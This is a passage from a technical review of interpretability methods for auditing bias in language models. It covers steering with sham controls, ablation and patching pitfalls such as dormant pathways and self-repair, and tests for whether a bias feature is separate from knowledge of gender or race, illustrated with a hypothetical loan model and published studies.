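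Comparing a direction with random ones is also an easy test to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of the activations in three of Raj's models, the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Adding a random direction therefore hardly changes whatever the later layers respond to. A common alternative is to randomly swap the labels within each pair of examples, then rebuild the direction from the same texts with the same method.

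Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found the opposite problem with shuffled labels. When they replayed 960 interventions on Qwen3-14B, about a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Every shuffled direction that beat the real direction's average effect had a similarity above 0.8. A sham that similar is largely the same direction, so its success is weak evidence against the original. The auditor should report each sham's cosine similarity to F as well as its effect.

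Raj used both kinds of sham and added a third, in which random directions disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did. On average, the real directions shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 12 points, while the shifts from all three shams stayed near zero. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a direction linked to whether Qwen2-7B's answers are correct. It set the scale of its pushes at 5% of the average activation size. Switching from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other way changed the outcome by 9.1 points for the learned direction and by less than 1 point for a random or perpendicular one.

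Learned directions can thus do much more than disturb a model. If Tripathy and Buckmann had used shams of equal length, their direction might well have passed too. That would have strengthened the second premise, that pushing on the feature flips decisions, but the gap would still have been missing.

### Removing a feature and going past removal

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote conversations in which the user hinted at their race, gender or age without stating it, for instance by mentioning Kwanzaa or using slang, and then asked for five films. Compared with matched neutral conversations, hints that the user was Black or a child shifted the recommendations of all five models they tested, so there was a behaviour to explain.

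In three of the models, they tried to undo the shift by removing the direction associated with the hints. With $v$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced the activations $h$ by

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

This multiplies the feature's value, $v \cdot h$, by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ the value becomes zero, which is exact removal. At $\alpha=5$, the highest strength used, the value becomes −4 times the original, so the intervention pushes strongly in the opposite direction instead of removing the feature.

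The difference matters a great deal for the results. In conversations that hinted at two attributes, the share of recommended films associated with the targeted attribute changed as follows:

| Model and hints | Attribute targeted | Strength 1 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −5.9 points | −12.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, race and gender | Race | −1.9 points | −9.2 points |
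| Mistral-7B, race and gender | Gender | −0.9 points | −16.9 points |

Changing the Mistral direction produced the largest fall in the study, 16.9 points, but removing it exactly had no clear effect. The direction could strongly change which films the model recommended, but there is little sign that its ordinary values did. Qwen's race direction is a better candidate for an actual cause. The targeted share fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model, hints and target when Yan, Wu and Le chose the best strength for each, but in only three at strength 1.

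Their first sham changed the activations too little. It used a random direction of the same length as the real one, but the formula rescales every direction to length 1, so matching the lengths had no effect. The size of the change depends on how much of the activations lies along the direction, which is usually very little for a random direction. They therefore ran a stricter sham, which pushed the activations along a random direction by as much as the real intervention changed them. At strength 1, it raised Qwen's share of race-associated films by 0.9 and 0.5 points in the two settings, so the falls in the table were not just a result of disturbing the activations.

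At strength 5, the stricter sham also changed what the recommended films were about, though it did not reproduce Qwen's fall in race-associated films. The models' lists overlapped with their original recommendations by only 39 to 59%, compared with 76 to 89% at strength 1. Yan, Wu and Le therefore treat exact removal as the cleaner causal test. But exact removal sets the feature to zero, which may not be its value in a neutral conversation.

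### When the name does not move the feature

Steering can also succeed on a feature that differs little between groups. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built an "expertise" direction by subtracting the average activations for sentences typical of a novice from those for sentences typical of an expert. They used it to score two Gemma models' and a Llama model's representations of a user's competence, and compared these scores with the models' behaviour, first in answering questions about 20 occupations.

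The internal and behavioural differences partly matched. Saying that the user was a child rather than an adult lowered both the expertise score and the reading level of the answers. Stated income also affected both. Race and gender changed the expertise scores but had little effect on reading level. The expertise scores did not always follow stereotypes. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to users who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or on a low income.

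In a second task, the models decided whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 resumes with names that suggested different races and genders. Steering with the expertise direction raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, or lowered it to 24.8%. But hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three models.

Fuentes and Mueller write in their main text that the internal signals differed between groups in this task too, but they report no significant differences in the expertise scores in their appendix. If the appendix is right, neither the internal nor the behavioural measure shows a racial gap. Steering shows only that the expertise feature can affect hiring, which is what an employer would want. For a racial bias to work through this feature, the candidate's name would also have to change the expertise score.

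### Dormant features as risk factors

A feature that doesn't affect a model's current decisions can't explain bias in them. It may still be worth knowing about, because it could affect decisions if the model is used differently.

Northcott's objection to Waters supports this reply. He argues that researchers partly choose which causes can count as actual when they choose a population. If the protein had been missing in some of the flies, it would have made an actual difference to their eyes too. A mortgage audit likewise covers one set of applications, one prompt and one version of the model. If the lender changes any of these, a feature that was only a potential cause could become an actual one.

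There is some reason to expect such changes. Fuentes and Mueller note that hostile prompts and further training have brought back behaviour that developers had trained models to avoid, and they suggest that hidden biases could resurface in the same way. Tripathy and Buckmann found that a search for new prompts or a small amount of retraining could create a large racial gap in Gemma's approvals, but they did not test whether the gap depended on the race-linked direction. To show that it did, they would need to neutralise the direction in the altered model and see whether the gap closed.

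Flipping decisions with a strong push is weak evidence of risk by itself. Pushing along a direction that tracks credit scores should flip mortgage decisions too, and a model may have many directions that do so if pushed hard enough. It is more useful to measure how far beyond its natural range a feature must be pushed before decisions change, much as toxicologists compare a harmful dose with people's usual exposure. If F reaches 4 in real applications, a model whose decisions start to change at 5 is a greater concern for the lender than one whose decisions start to change at 30.

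## How ablation and patching can give the wrong answer

Patching sets F to a value from a real run, so it avoids the oversized changes that make steering hard to interpret. But patching and ablation can still produce false positives, where a feature seems to cause a bias it doesn't cause, and false negatives, where a feature that does cause the bias seems to have no effect.

### Damage from unnatural states

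Suppose that two neurons in the loan model together represent the month of an application, like the hand of a clock. Their values always lie on a circle around zero, so either one can be zero, but never both at once. Mean ablation sets each neuron to its average, which is zero, and so puts the pair at the centre of the circle. No real application does that. The later layers never had to handle this state in training, so decisions might change even if the month normally makes no difference to them. (The circle is adapted from Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, who credits it to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.)

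*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, while others trigger otherwise dormant behaviour. The paper offers a way to keep altered activations closer to natural ones, which worked in simple settings, but no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. One reason this is hard, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), is that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so a detector can't be tested against known answers.

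The auditor can at least check whether the patched state is typical. She can record a layer's activations on several thousand unaltered applications, measure how far each patched list of activations is from its nearest real neighbour, and compare this with the distances between real lists. In the clock example, real points have close neighbours, but the centre is a full radius away from all of them. Checking each neuron separately would have missed this. The distance check may still miss a small departure in an important direction, because it combines thousands of numbers, so it helps to check single directions too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) does this by treating zero and mean ablation as pushes of different sizes in the same direction, and it finds that some of these pushes go beyond the range of natural values.

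A sham control for patching is to copy F between two runs of the same application under different White-associated names. Like the real patch, this mixes parts of two runs, but it leaves the race suggested by the name unchanged. If it flips as many decisions as the real patch, the real patch's flips are probably not due to race.

Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with disruption. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region involved in zebra finch song. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing immediately, but birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The sudden silencing seems to disrupt other circuits that depend on the region. Ablating part of a language model is more like the temporary silencing, because the model's weights stay fixed, so it can't adapt. If the bank's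 engineers deleted F and then retrained the model, they might get a different result from the auditor's.

### Activating a dormant pathway

Patching can also produce a false positive that looks exactly like a correct result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen, and a layer with only two neurons can illustrate it.

Call the neurons' values $h_1$ and $h_2$. A Black-associated name raises $h_1$ from 0 to 2, but later layers ignore $h_1$. They do respond to $h_2$, but $h_2$ is 0 in every real run. The name affects the decision by another route that bypasses both neurons. The lead of "approve" over "deny" is

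$$\text{lead} = b - 2h_2,$$

where $b$ is 1 under the White-associated name and −1 under the Black-associated one. Now suppose that the auditor patches the direction

$$D = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which is 0 under the White-associated name and about 1.41 under the other.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name | 0 | 0 | 1 | Approved |
| Black-associated name | 2 | 0 | −1 | Denied |
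| Black-associated name, D from the other run | 1 | −1 | 1 | Approved |
| White-associated name, D from the other run | 1 | 1 | −1 | Denied |
| Black-associated name, both neurons from the other run | 0 | 0 | −1 | Denied |

Neutralising D removes the whole effect of the name, so D passes the test of necessity. Changing D alone reproduces the whole effect, so it also passes the test of sufficiency. Yet in runs without these interventions, neither neuron contributes to the difference between the decisions.

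The patch changes the output because it copies the sum D but not the neuron values that produced it. D is high under the Black-associated name only because $h_1$ is high. The smallest change that brings D down to 0 lowers both neurons by 1. The change in $h_1$ has no effect on later layers, but they are affected by $h_2$, which had not changed before the patch. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant. A direction that combines the two correlates with the name because of $h_1$ and influences the output because of $h_2$.

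Several checks would expose this. Patching only $h_2$, the part of D that later layers can read, has no effect because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs. Patching both neurons also has no effect, as the last row shows. The typicality check would show that $h_2$ is never −1 in a real run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smallest GPT-2. The model had to complete texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". To search for a direction that carried the order of the two names, they trained a direction to have the desired effect when patched. One search covered a block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task. At least 2,304 of the block's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on later layers, so the block contains many disconnected directions. The other search covered the residual stream after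 the same layer.

| What they patched | Fall in the correct name's lead | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the neuron block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole neuron block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the block cut the lead almost in half, but patching the entire block slightly increased it. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction was an "interpretability illusion". They considered the residual-stream direction genuine because it kept most of its effect when they patched only its readable part.

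Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They showed that a direction everyone agrees is genuine can fail the readable-part test. Their example, taken from Makelov and colleagues, is a network with three neurons. It copies its input $x$ into $h_1$ and $h_3$, keeps $h_2$ at 0, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$. The third neuron carries the signal, and patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the output depends on $h_2$ and $h_3$ only through the combination $2h_2+h_3$, and the $h_3$ direction is mostly perpendicular to the direction of that combination. Patching only the readable part of $h_3$ raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full increase.

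They also thought a direction that flips only 4.2% of predictions should count as a failure to find anything. They argued that the percentage fall in the lead can be misleading, because moving a model from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence cuts its lead by about half without changing its behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often share one signal, so a component that moves the lead halfway could matter even if it flips no predictions by itself.

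There is also disagreement about what patching D reveals. In the two-neuron layer, $-2h_2$ equals $-(h_1+h_2)+(h_1-h_2)$, so we could say that a Black-associated name lowers the lead by 2 through D and raises it by 2 through $h_1-h_2$, and that the two effects cancel in every real run. On this description, D is a real mediator and patching it reveals something true about the network. Makelov and colleagues recognised that this description is possible, but doubted that real models contain so many perfectly cancelling pairs.

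The bank could close the gap in this example by holding D at its White-associated value, but it would be wrong to report that D produces the gap. The name would still affect decisions by the other route, and the repair would work only because an artificial signal exactly cancelled that effect. A different prompt could easily make the cancellation fail.

This debate predates 2025, but newer work hasn't settled how often dormant pathways mislead researchers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the absence of such pathways among the assumptions behind patching. Lin and Liu audited ten prominent interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out its assumptions, although six discussed them in part.

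### Compensation by later layers

An intervention can give a false negative because the rest of the model reacts to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might lead it to develop backups. They also found that late blocks of neurons lower the score of the most likely next token. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that in the task with Mary and John, components that oppose the right answer weaken when researchers ablate the heads that promote it.

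*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of the compensation to normalisation, which rescales a model's activations to a standard size before each layer uses them. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so rescaling enlarges what remains. The paper attributes another part to small sets of neurons. The amount of compensation varied between inputs, so an average can hide applications on which compensation was nearly complete.

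Suppose that an application under a Black-associated name has a lead of −0.3, and that F contributes −0.5 to it. Neutralising F should raise the lead to 0.2, and the model should approve the loan. But layer 30 then lowers the lead by 0.4 in response, so the lead ends up at −0.2 and the model still denies the loan. The auditor sees the lead change by only 0.1.

She can measure the compensation by neutralising F again while holding layer 30's output at its value from the original run. The lead then rises to 0.2, and the difference between the two results, 0.4, is the amount layer 30 had compensated for. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a similar procedure to check its method of finding backup components. The method removes a known set of components and looks for others whose own removal then has a larger effect than before. The paper also tested this method on eight models outside the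 GPT-2 family. As an independent check, it removes the known set, freezes each candidate at its original output and counts any further loss as the repair that the candidate had provided. The two measures tended to agree. However, freezing is also an intervention and can itself put the model in an unnatural state.

The auditor found that F contributed −0.5 to the model's actual decision, but that deleting F would raise the lead by only 0.1. The bank needs the first number to explain the denial and the second to predict whether deleting F would help.

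More recent work suggests that layers counteract one another even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of the seven model families studied, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while the contributions of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mutually reinforcing. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution sometimes led the next layer to add part of it back, most strongly in the earlier layers. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in an unusual state and that this last effect may have a separate cause.

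The correction also varies by direction. The next layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others by about half. An auditor who patches F in a single layer might see almost no effect because the next layer cancels that direction, so she should try several layers. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, which much of the early work on ablation used, so results about compensation in GPT-2 may not hold for newer models.

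### Two features that are each enough

Redundancy can hide a cause even if nothing compensates for the removed part. Mueller gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so someone who tested the rocks by removing one at a time would conclude that neither broke the bottle.

The logic-gate case where a high value of either F or G is enough for a denial works the same way. Suppose Black-associated names raise both features in the 60 applications that lose their approval. The auditor can neutralise the features in the runs with Black-associated names, or raise them in the runs with White-associated names.

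| Features changed | Approvals under Black-associated names, after neutralising | Approvals under White-associated names, after raising |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 340 | 400 |
| F only | 340 | 340 |
| G only | 340 | 340 |
| Both | 400 | 340 |

If she neutralised one feature at a time, she would wrongly conclude that neither F nor G contributes to the gap. She can discover her mistake by neutralising them together or by raising each one separately. Mueller recommends combining ablation with this second kind of test.

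Neutralising features together takes many runs when she doesn't know which ones belong together. Fifty candidate features form 1,225 pairs, so testing every pair on 1,000 applications would take about 1.2 million runs. There are also 19,600 triples. Raising each feature separately takes only 50,000 runs. She could also neutralise all 50 at once and, if the gap closes, restore them in groups to find which ones matter. But changing 50 features together is more likely to damage the model, so she would need a sham control of the same size.

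In a related case, which philosophers call preemption, one cause prevents another from acting. If the first child's rock breaks the bottle early, the second child's rock has nothing left to break. Similarly, a backup component in a language model contributes little until someone removes the main one. Researchers can look for backups by removing a component they already know about and searching again. When two causes act at the same time, researchers have no known component to start from.

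Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown this second kind of redundancy in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. This is another reason for the auditor to record score changes as well as flipped decisions.

Brains can have partly redundant components too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make. When researchers briefly silenced a planning area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. If they had silenced only one side, they could have concluded that the area wasn't needed.

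### Neurons for race in clinical notes

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, January 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a partial failure. The study gave three models sentences from clinical notes that hinted at a patient's race, for instance by mentioning an interpreter or a country of origin. The models had to label each patient as White, Black or Asian. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B made the same mistake 27 times. Mistral-7B's most common mistake was labelling White patients as Black, which it did 16 times.

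To look for a cause, they trained probes for race and selected neurons in the last four layers whose outputs aligned with the probes' directions. They found "direct" neurons using notes that stated a patient's race, and "indirect" neurons using notes that only hinted at it. They then set these neurons to negative values at least five times as large as their normal activations, and checked the models' answers in the cases the models had got wrong.

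Changing the indirect neurons left many of the original errors in place, but changing the direct neurons eliminated the original wrong label in all three models. At the lowest strength, changing the direct neurons corrected every such error in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Hu, Li and Gao conclude that a small set of neurons cannot fully explain or control biased behaviour. Their results support this for the indirect neurons, but the direct neurons did control which wrong label the models gave.

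However, the direct neurons may not explain why the models made those errors. They sit close to the output, and many promote words such as "Asian", so forcing them to be strongly negative should suppress that answer whatever led the model to it. Llama's indirect neurons for Asian identity were more active than its direct ones, but changing them had less effect. Hu, Li and Gao suggest that other parts of the network may have compensated. Alternatively, the model may never have relied on the indirect neurons. Changing both sets together would test for redundancy, and freezing later components would test for compensation.

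The strongest intervention, at 20 times the normal activations, clearly damaged Qwen's output, turning 63% of its answers into "Unknown", which was not one of the options. An auditor who counted only how often the wrong label disappeared would have called this a success. The mortgage experiment would have hidden the damage completely because it forced a choice between A and B.

### How the choice of ablation changes the verdict

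Researchers can disagree about a component only because they removed it in different ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) studied this problem in circuits, sets of components that supposedly carry out a task together. A standard test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the model's performance remains. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, the original study reported that 87% of the correct name's lead over the other name remained. Miller and colleagues varied the method in ways that seemed equally reasonable and got some results above 100% and others below 0%.

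Replacing activations with averages gave higher scores than replacing them with values from other prompts, and ablating connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components. Averaging the percentages for each prompt also gave a much higher figure than computing one percentage from the average leads. The percentage for a single prompt could reach tens of thousands, so a good average did not mean that the circuit worked reliably.

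A second example shows why the replacement value matters. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation, it scored 0%. The replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport, so they added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing the evidence for the right one.

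Each kind of ablation therefore depends on a different assumption.

| Replacement | What the auditor has to assume | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero means that the information is absent | Zero may itself be a strong signal |
| Average | The average is neutral and later layers can handle it | No real input may produce the average |
| Value from another input | That input carries no misleading information about the decision | It may supply evidence for a different answer |
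| Noise in the input | The noise destroys the property but leaves other processing intact | It may damage the whole computation |
| Value from the paired run | The two runs differ only in the property under test | The names may also differ in length or rarity |

Two kinds of ablation can give different results and both be correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny artificial network whose program they knew exactly. One connection carried only the position of each token, which was the same for every input. Zero ablation destroyed this information, which made the connection seem necessary, while resample ablation replaced it with identical information from another input, so the connection seemed irrelevant. The network needed the positions, but the positions couldn't explain why it treated two inputs differently.

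In a name audit, the auditor wants to explain a difference between two runs, so patching from the paired run is usually the best fit. Zero ablation might show that the model needs F to process loan applications at all, but that would not by itself explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues point out that the effect of one kind of ablation does not show that a behaviour has a unique location.

These results are from 2024, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* still describes the choice of ablation as changing which components seem responsible. The auditor should therefore try several kinds of ablation and report all the results. She should also decide which kind answers her question before she sees any results, or she could choose the one that gives the result she expected.

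## Telling a bias feature from a feature for race or gender

Even if the auditor avoids these mistakes and shows that neutralising F closes the outcome gap, she can't be sure that F is specifically a "bias feature". It may be a general feature for race that the model also uses for things the bank wants it to do.

Most research on this problem concerns gender, because many English sentences establish a person's gender and many others leave the reader to guess it. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) contrasts "The king laughed because" with "The salesperson laughed because". A model should predict "he" after the first, since kings are male. If it strongly predicts "he" after the second, it is relying on a stereotype.

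A model represents gender if its activations track gender. It can use this representation legitimately, to pick the right pronoun for a king or to answer that Maria Skłodowska-Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. It uses gender unfairly if it turns down a woman's loan application that it would have approved from a man. An ablation that closes the gap in loan outcomes between men and women may have removed the representation and both uses of it. Similarly, an ablation meant to remove racial bias could leave the model unable to represent race, which a bank would not want if it also used the model to sort complaints about racial discrimination.

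### Selectivity and double dissociation

An intervention is selective if it changes its target much more than it changes anything else. (Hewitt and Liang used the same word for a property of probes.) To claim that F is specifically a bias feature, the auditor needs an intervention on F that reduces the bias without changing the model's knowledge of the attribute.

Even that would not prove that the two are separate. Suppose the loan model approves women 6 percentage points less often than men with identical applications, and also writes each applicant's file note, which has to use the right pronoun. If the auditor intervenes on feature A and the gap falls to 1.8 points while the pronouns stay as accurate as before, the result is what neuroscientists call a single dissociation.

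One shared feature could produce the same result. Suppose its value is normally 10, the gap is proportional to that value, and the pronouns stay correct as long as the value is above 2. Reducing the value to 3 would cut the gap by 70% and leave every pronoun correct, because pronoun choice is less sensitive to the reduction.

A double dissociation rules this out. It requires a second intervention with the opposite pattern:

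| Intervention | Outcome gap | Pronouns correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points | 98% |
| On feature A | 1.8 points | 98% |
| On feature B | 6 points | 60% |

If the pronouns and the gap both depended on one shared feature, spoiling the pronouns would require pushing that feature below 2. The gap would then fall below 1.2 points, so the result in the last row would be impossible.

### Bias that survived its own removal

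An early warning about selective removal came from word embeddings, fixed lists of numbers for words that researchers used widely before today's language models. One popular method defined the gender bias of a word $w$ as

$$w \cdot (\text{he} - \text{she}),$$

and made this zero for every word that isn't inherently gendered. By that measure the bias was gone.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, used other measures to check whether the treatment had removed gender information. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" before the treatment and the 500 most towards "she", and had an algorithm sort the treated words into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the old leanings for 92.5% of the words. A classifier trained on 1,000 treated words predicted the old leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. For a second method, which tried to confine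 gender to a single number in each word's list of numbers, the clustering figure was 85.6% and the classifier figure was 96.5%.

The treatment barely changed most distances between words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

These results show only that information about gender could still be detected. Gonen and Goldberg did not build a hiring system on the treated embeddings to test whether it would discriminate, though they argued that it would have ample opportunity to. The results also mean that the loan auditor can't use the same measure to remove a bias and to confirm that it is gone.

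### Whether "gender bias circuit" names anything

A more radical objection is that there may be no separate bias feature to find. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on gender bias circuits raises this objection to several well-known attempts to locate gender bias, including that of Vig and colleagues. It argues that removing a gender direction strongly enough to lower bias scores always damages legitimate uses of gender too. Different methods also find the bias in different components. The case study concludes that bias and knowledge use the same mechanisms, so "gender bias circuit" may not name a separable thing, and more evidence could not establish that one has been found.

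The Mechanistic Validity website lists no author or institution. Its summary of what each intervention damages uses arrows and question marks instead of measurements, and the entry for gender knowledge is a question mark for the attention heads that Vig and colleagues found. The website's verdict therefore deserves little weight on its own, but readers can test its argument against other researchers' measurements.

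*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) provides the best evidence that models use some of the same components for gender stereotypes and gender facts. Veloso and Schütze wrote prompts in which gender follows from a fact ("The sister identifies as") and prompts in which it follows only from a stereotype ("The nurse identifies as"). For each kind, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for naming a gender from a stereotype alone also reproduced the model's full performance at naming a gender from a pronoun.

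They then found the 50 neurons that contributed most to Llama naming a gender based on a stereotype, and set them to zero. The table gives the average probability of each answer. The neutral answer is a word such as "they" or "person".

| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, before | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotyped, after | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |
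| Factual, before | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Factual, after | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The ablation lowered the stereotyped answer by 21 points and the correct factual answer by 12, but on the stereotyped prompts the model mostly switched to neutral answers. Counting only the two gendered answers, the stereotyped one's share fell from 70% to 66%, while the correct factual one's share fell from 93% to 87%. By that measure, the ablation damaged factual knowledge more than the stereotype. Testing only the stereotyped prompts would have missed that damage and made the ablation look successful.

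This shows that the most obvious choice of neurons is not selective, but a better choice may exist. Veloso and Schütze picked the neurons for their effect on stereotyped answers and did not exclude those that factual answers also depend on. They themselves warn against "unfiltered" ablation.

We should expect a model's gender bias and its knowledge of gender to share some components even if the two are separable. To get from "nurse" to "she", a model might first link nurses to women and then turn "female" into "she". To get from "sister" to "she", it would need a different first step but could reuse the second. The two circuits would overlap heavily, and ablating the shared step would ruin both, while ablating the link from nurses to women would remove only the stereotype.

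### Partial separation

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited about a third of the layers in several Llama models to try to remove gender stereotypes while keeping factual information about gender. One version of the edit removed whatever was correlated with the stereotypes of 219 professions. Another did the same but spared the directions most closely tied to factual gender, which they identified from pairs such as "king" and "queen".

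To measure the result, they gave the models prompts about other professions and fitted the equation

$$P(\text{he})-P(\text{she}) = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b,$$

where $x_s$ is how strongly people associate the word with men by stereotype, and $x_f$ how strongly by definition. The coefficient $a_s$ then measures how much stereotypes influence the model, and $a_f$ how much facts do. They also used WinoBias, comparing the models' accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype with their accuracy on sentences that contradict it.

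| Model | Stereotype influence $a_s$ | Factual influence $a_f$ | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, unedited | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 |
| Stereotypes erased | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 |
| Stereotypes erased, facts protected | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 0.262 | 0.333 | 36.8 |
| Stereotypes erased | 0.084 | 0.157 | 18.8 |
| Stereotypes erased, facts protected | 0.140 | 0.209 | 18.7 |

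In Llama 3, both edits halved the WinoBias gap, but the protective edit kept 63% of the factual influence and the other kept only 47%. The same reduction in bias can therefore come with different losses of knowledge, which counts against the idea that bias and knowledge always fall together. However, the protective edit also kept more of the stereotype influence, 53% compared with 32%, so it looks more selective when bias is measured by the WinoBias gap than by stereotype influence. These results are some way short of a double dissociation, because no edit in the table left factual influence intact and the table doesn't include the opposite intervention, which would damage knowledge and spare the stereotypes.

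Their analysis of one layer in the 13-billion-parameter model may explain why stereotypes are hard to separate from factual gender. A few directions were strongly related to factual gender, while stereotypes were spread over many directions, each only weakly related to them. This fits the finding in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) that ablating any single neuron lowered the likelihood of stereotyped text by at most 0.03%. A stereotype may therefore be separable from factual knowledge even if no single feature is the bias feature.

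### Removing what people judge irrelevant

A bias feature is easier to tell from a gender feature when the model has no legitimate use for gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They included only male professors and female nurses in the training data, so the classifier could get perfect training accuracy by using gender alone.

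They used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that mattered most to the classifier's accuracy. For each feature, they read texts that activated it and looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. One reason for judging a feature irrelevant was that it promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. Then they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answers would be correct if read as guesses of the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

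| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is good evidence that the classifier relied on gender through those features, and that removing them affected its use of gender more than its use of profession. Marks and colleagues chose the features without using biographies of female professors or male nurses. When they did use such biographies, to pick the 55 features that contributed most to guessing gender, profession accuracy was the same but accuracy for the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

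The experiment does not separate bias from knowledge of gender. Using gender at all was a mistake in this task, so a method that erased gender completely would have scored just as well. The accuracies don't measure whether Pythia could still resolve a pronoun afterwards.

A later blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, found that much simpler methods did almost as well as SHIFT, the method from Marks and colleagues. Removing only the 10 features found right after the word embeddings gave 85.6% accuracy, and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training on an earlier layer gave 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% for the worst group, without an autoencoder. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, word deletion gave only 86.5% accuracy.

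A commenter on the post accepted the criticism but pointed out that you can only delete gendered words if you already know that gender is the problem. Inspecting features could reveal a misleading cue that nobody had thought of. According to the post, researchers have since got promising results with similar methods on harder data, though still in fairly artificial settings.

The loan auditor could just as simply hide the applicant's name from the model. If that closes the gap, the bank may not need to delete F. But the model could still infer race from other details, such as membership in a Black student association, and in those cases intervening on F might have an effect that hiding the name doesn't.

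### Anthropic's steering study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested selectivity in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic steered each of 29 features related to social bias or political views at strengths from −20 to 20. It measured the effects on two general-knowledge tests, a question-answering test covering nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

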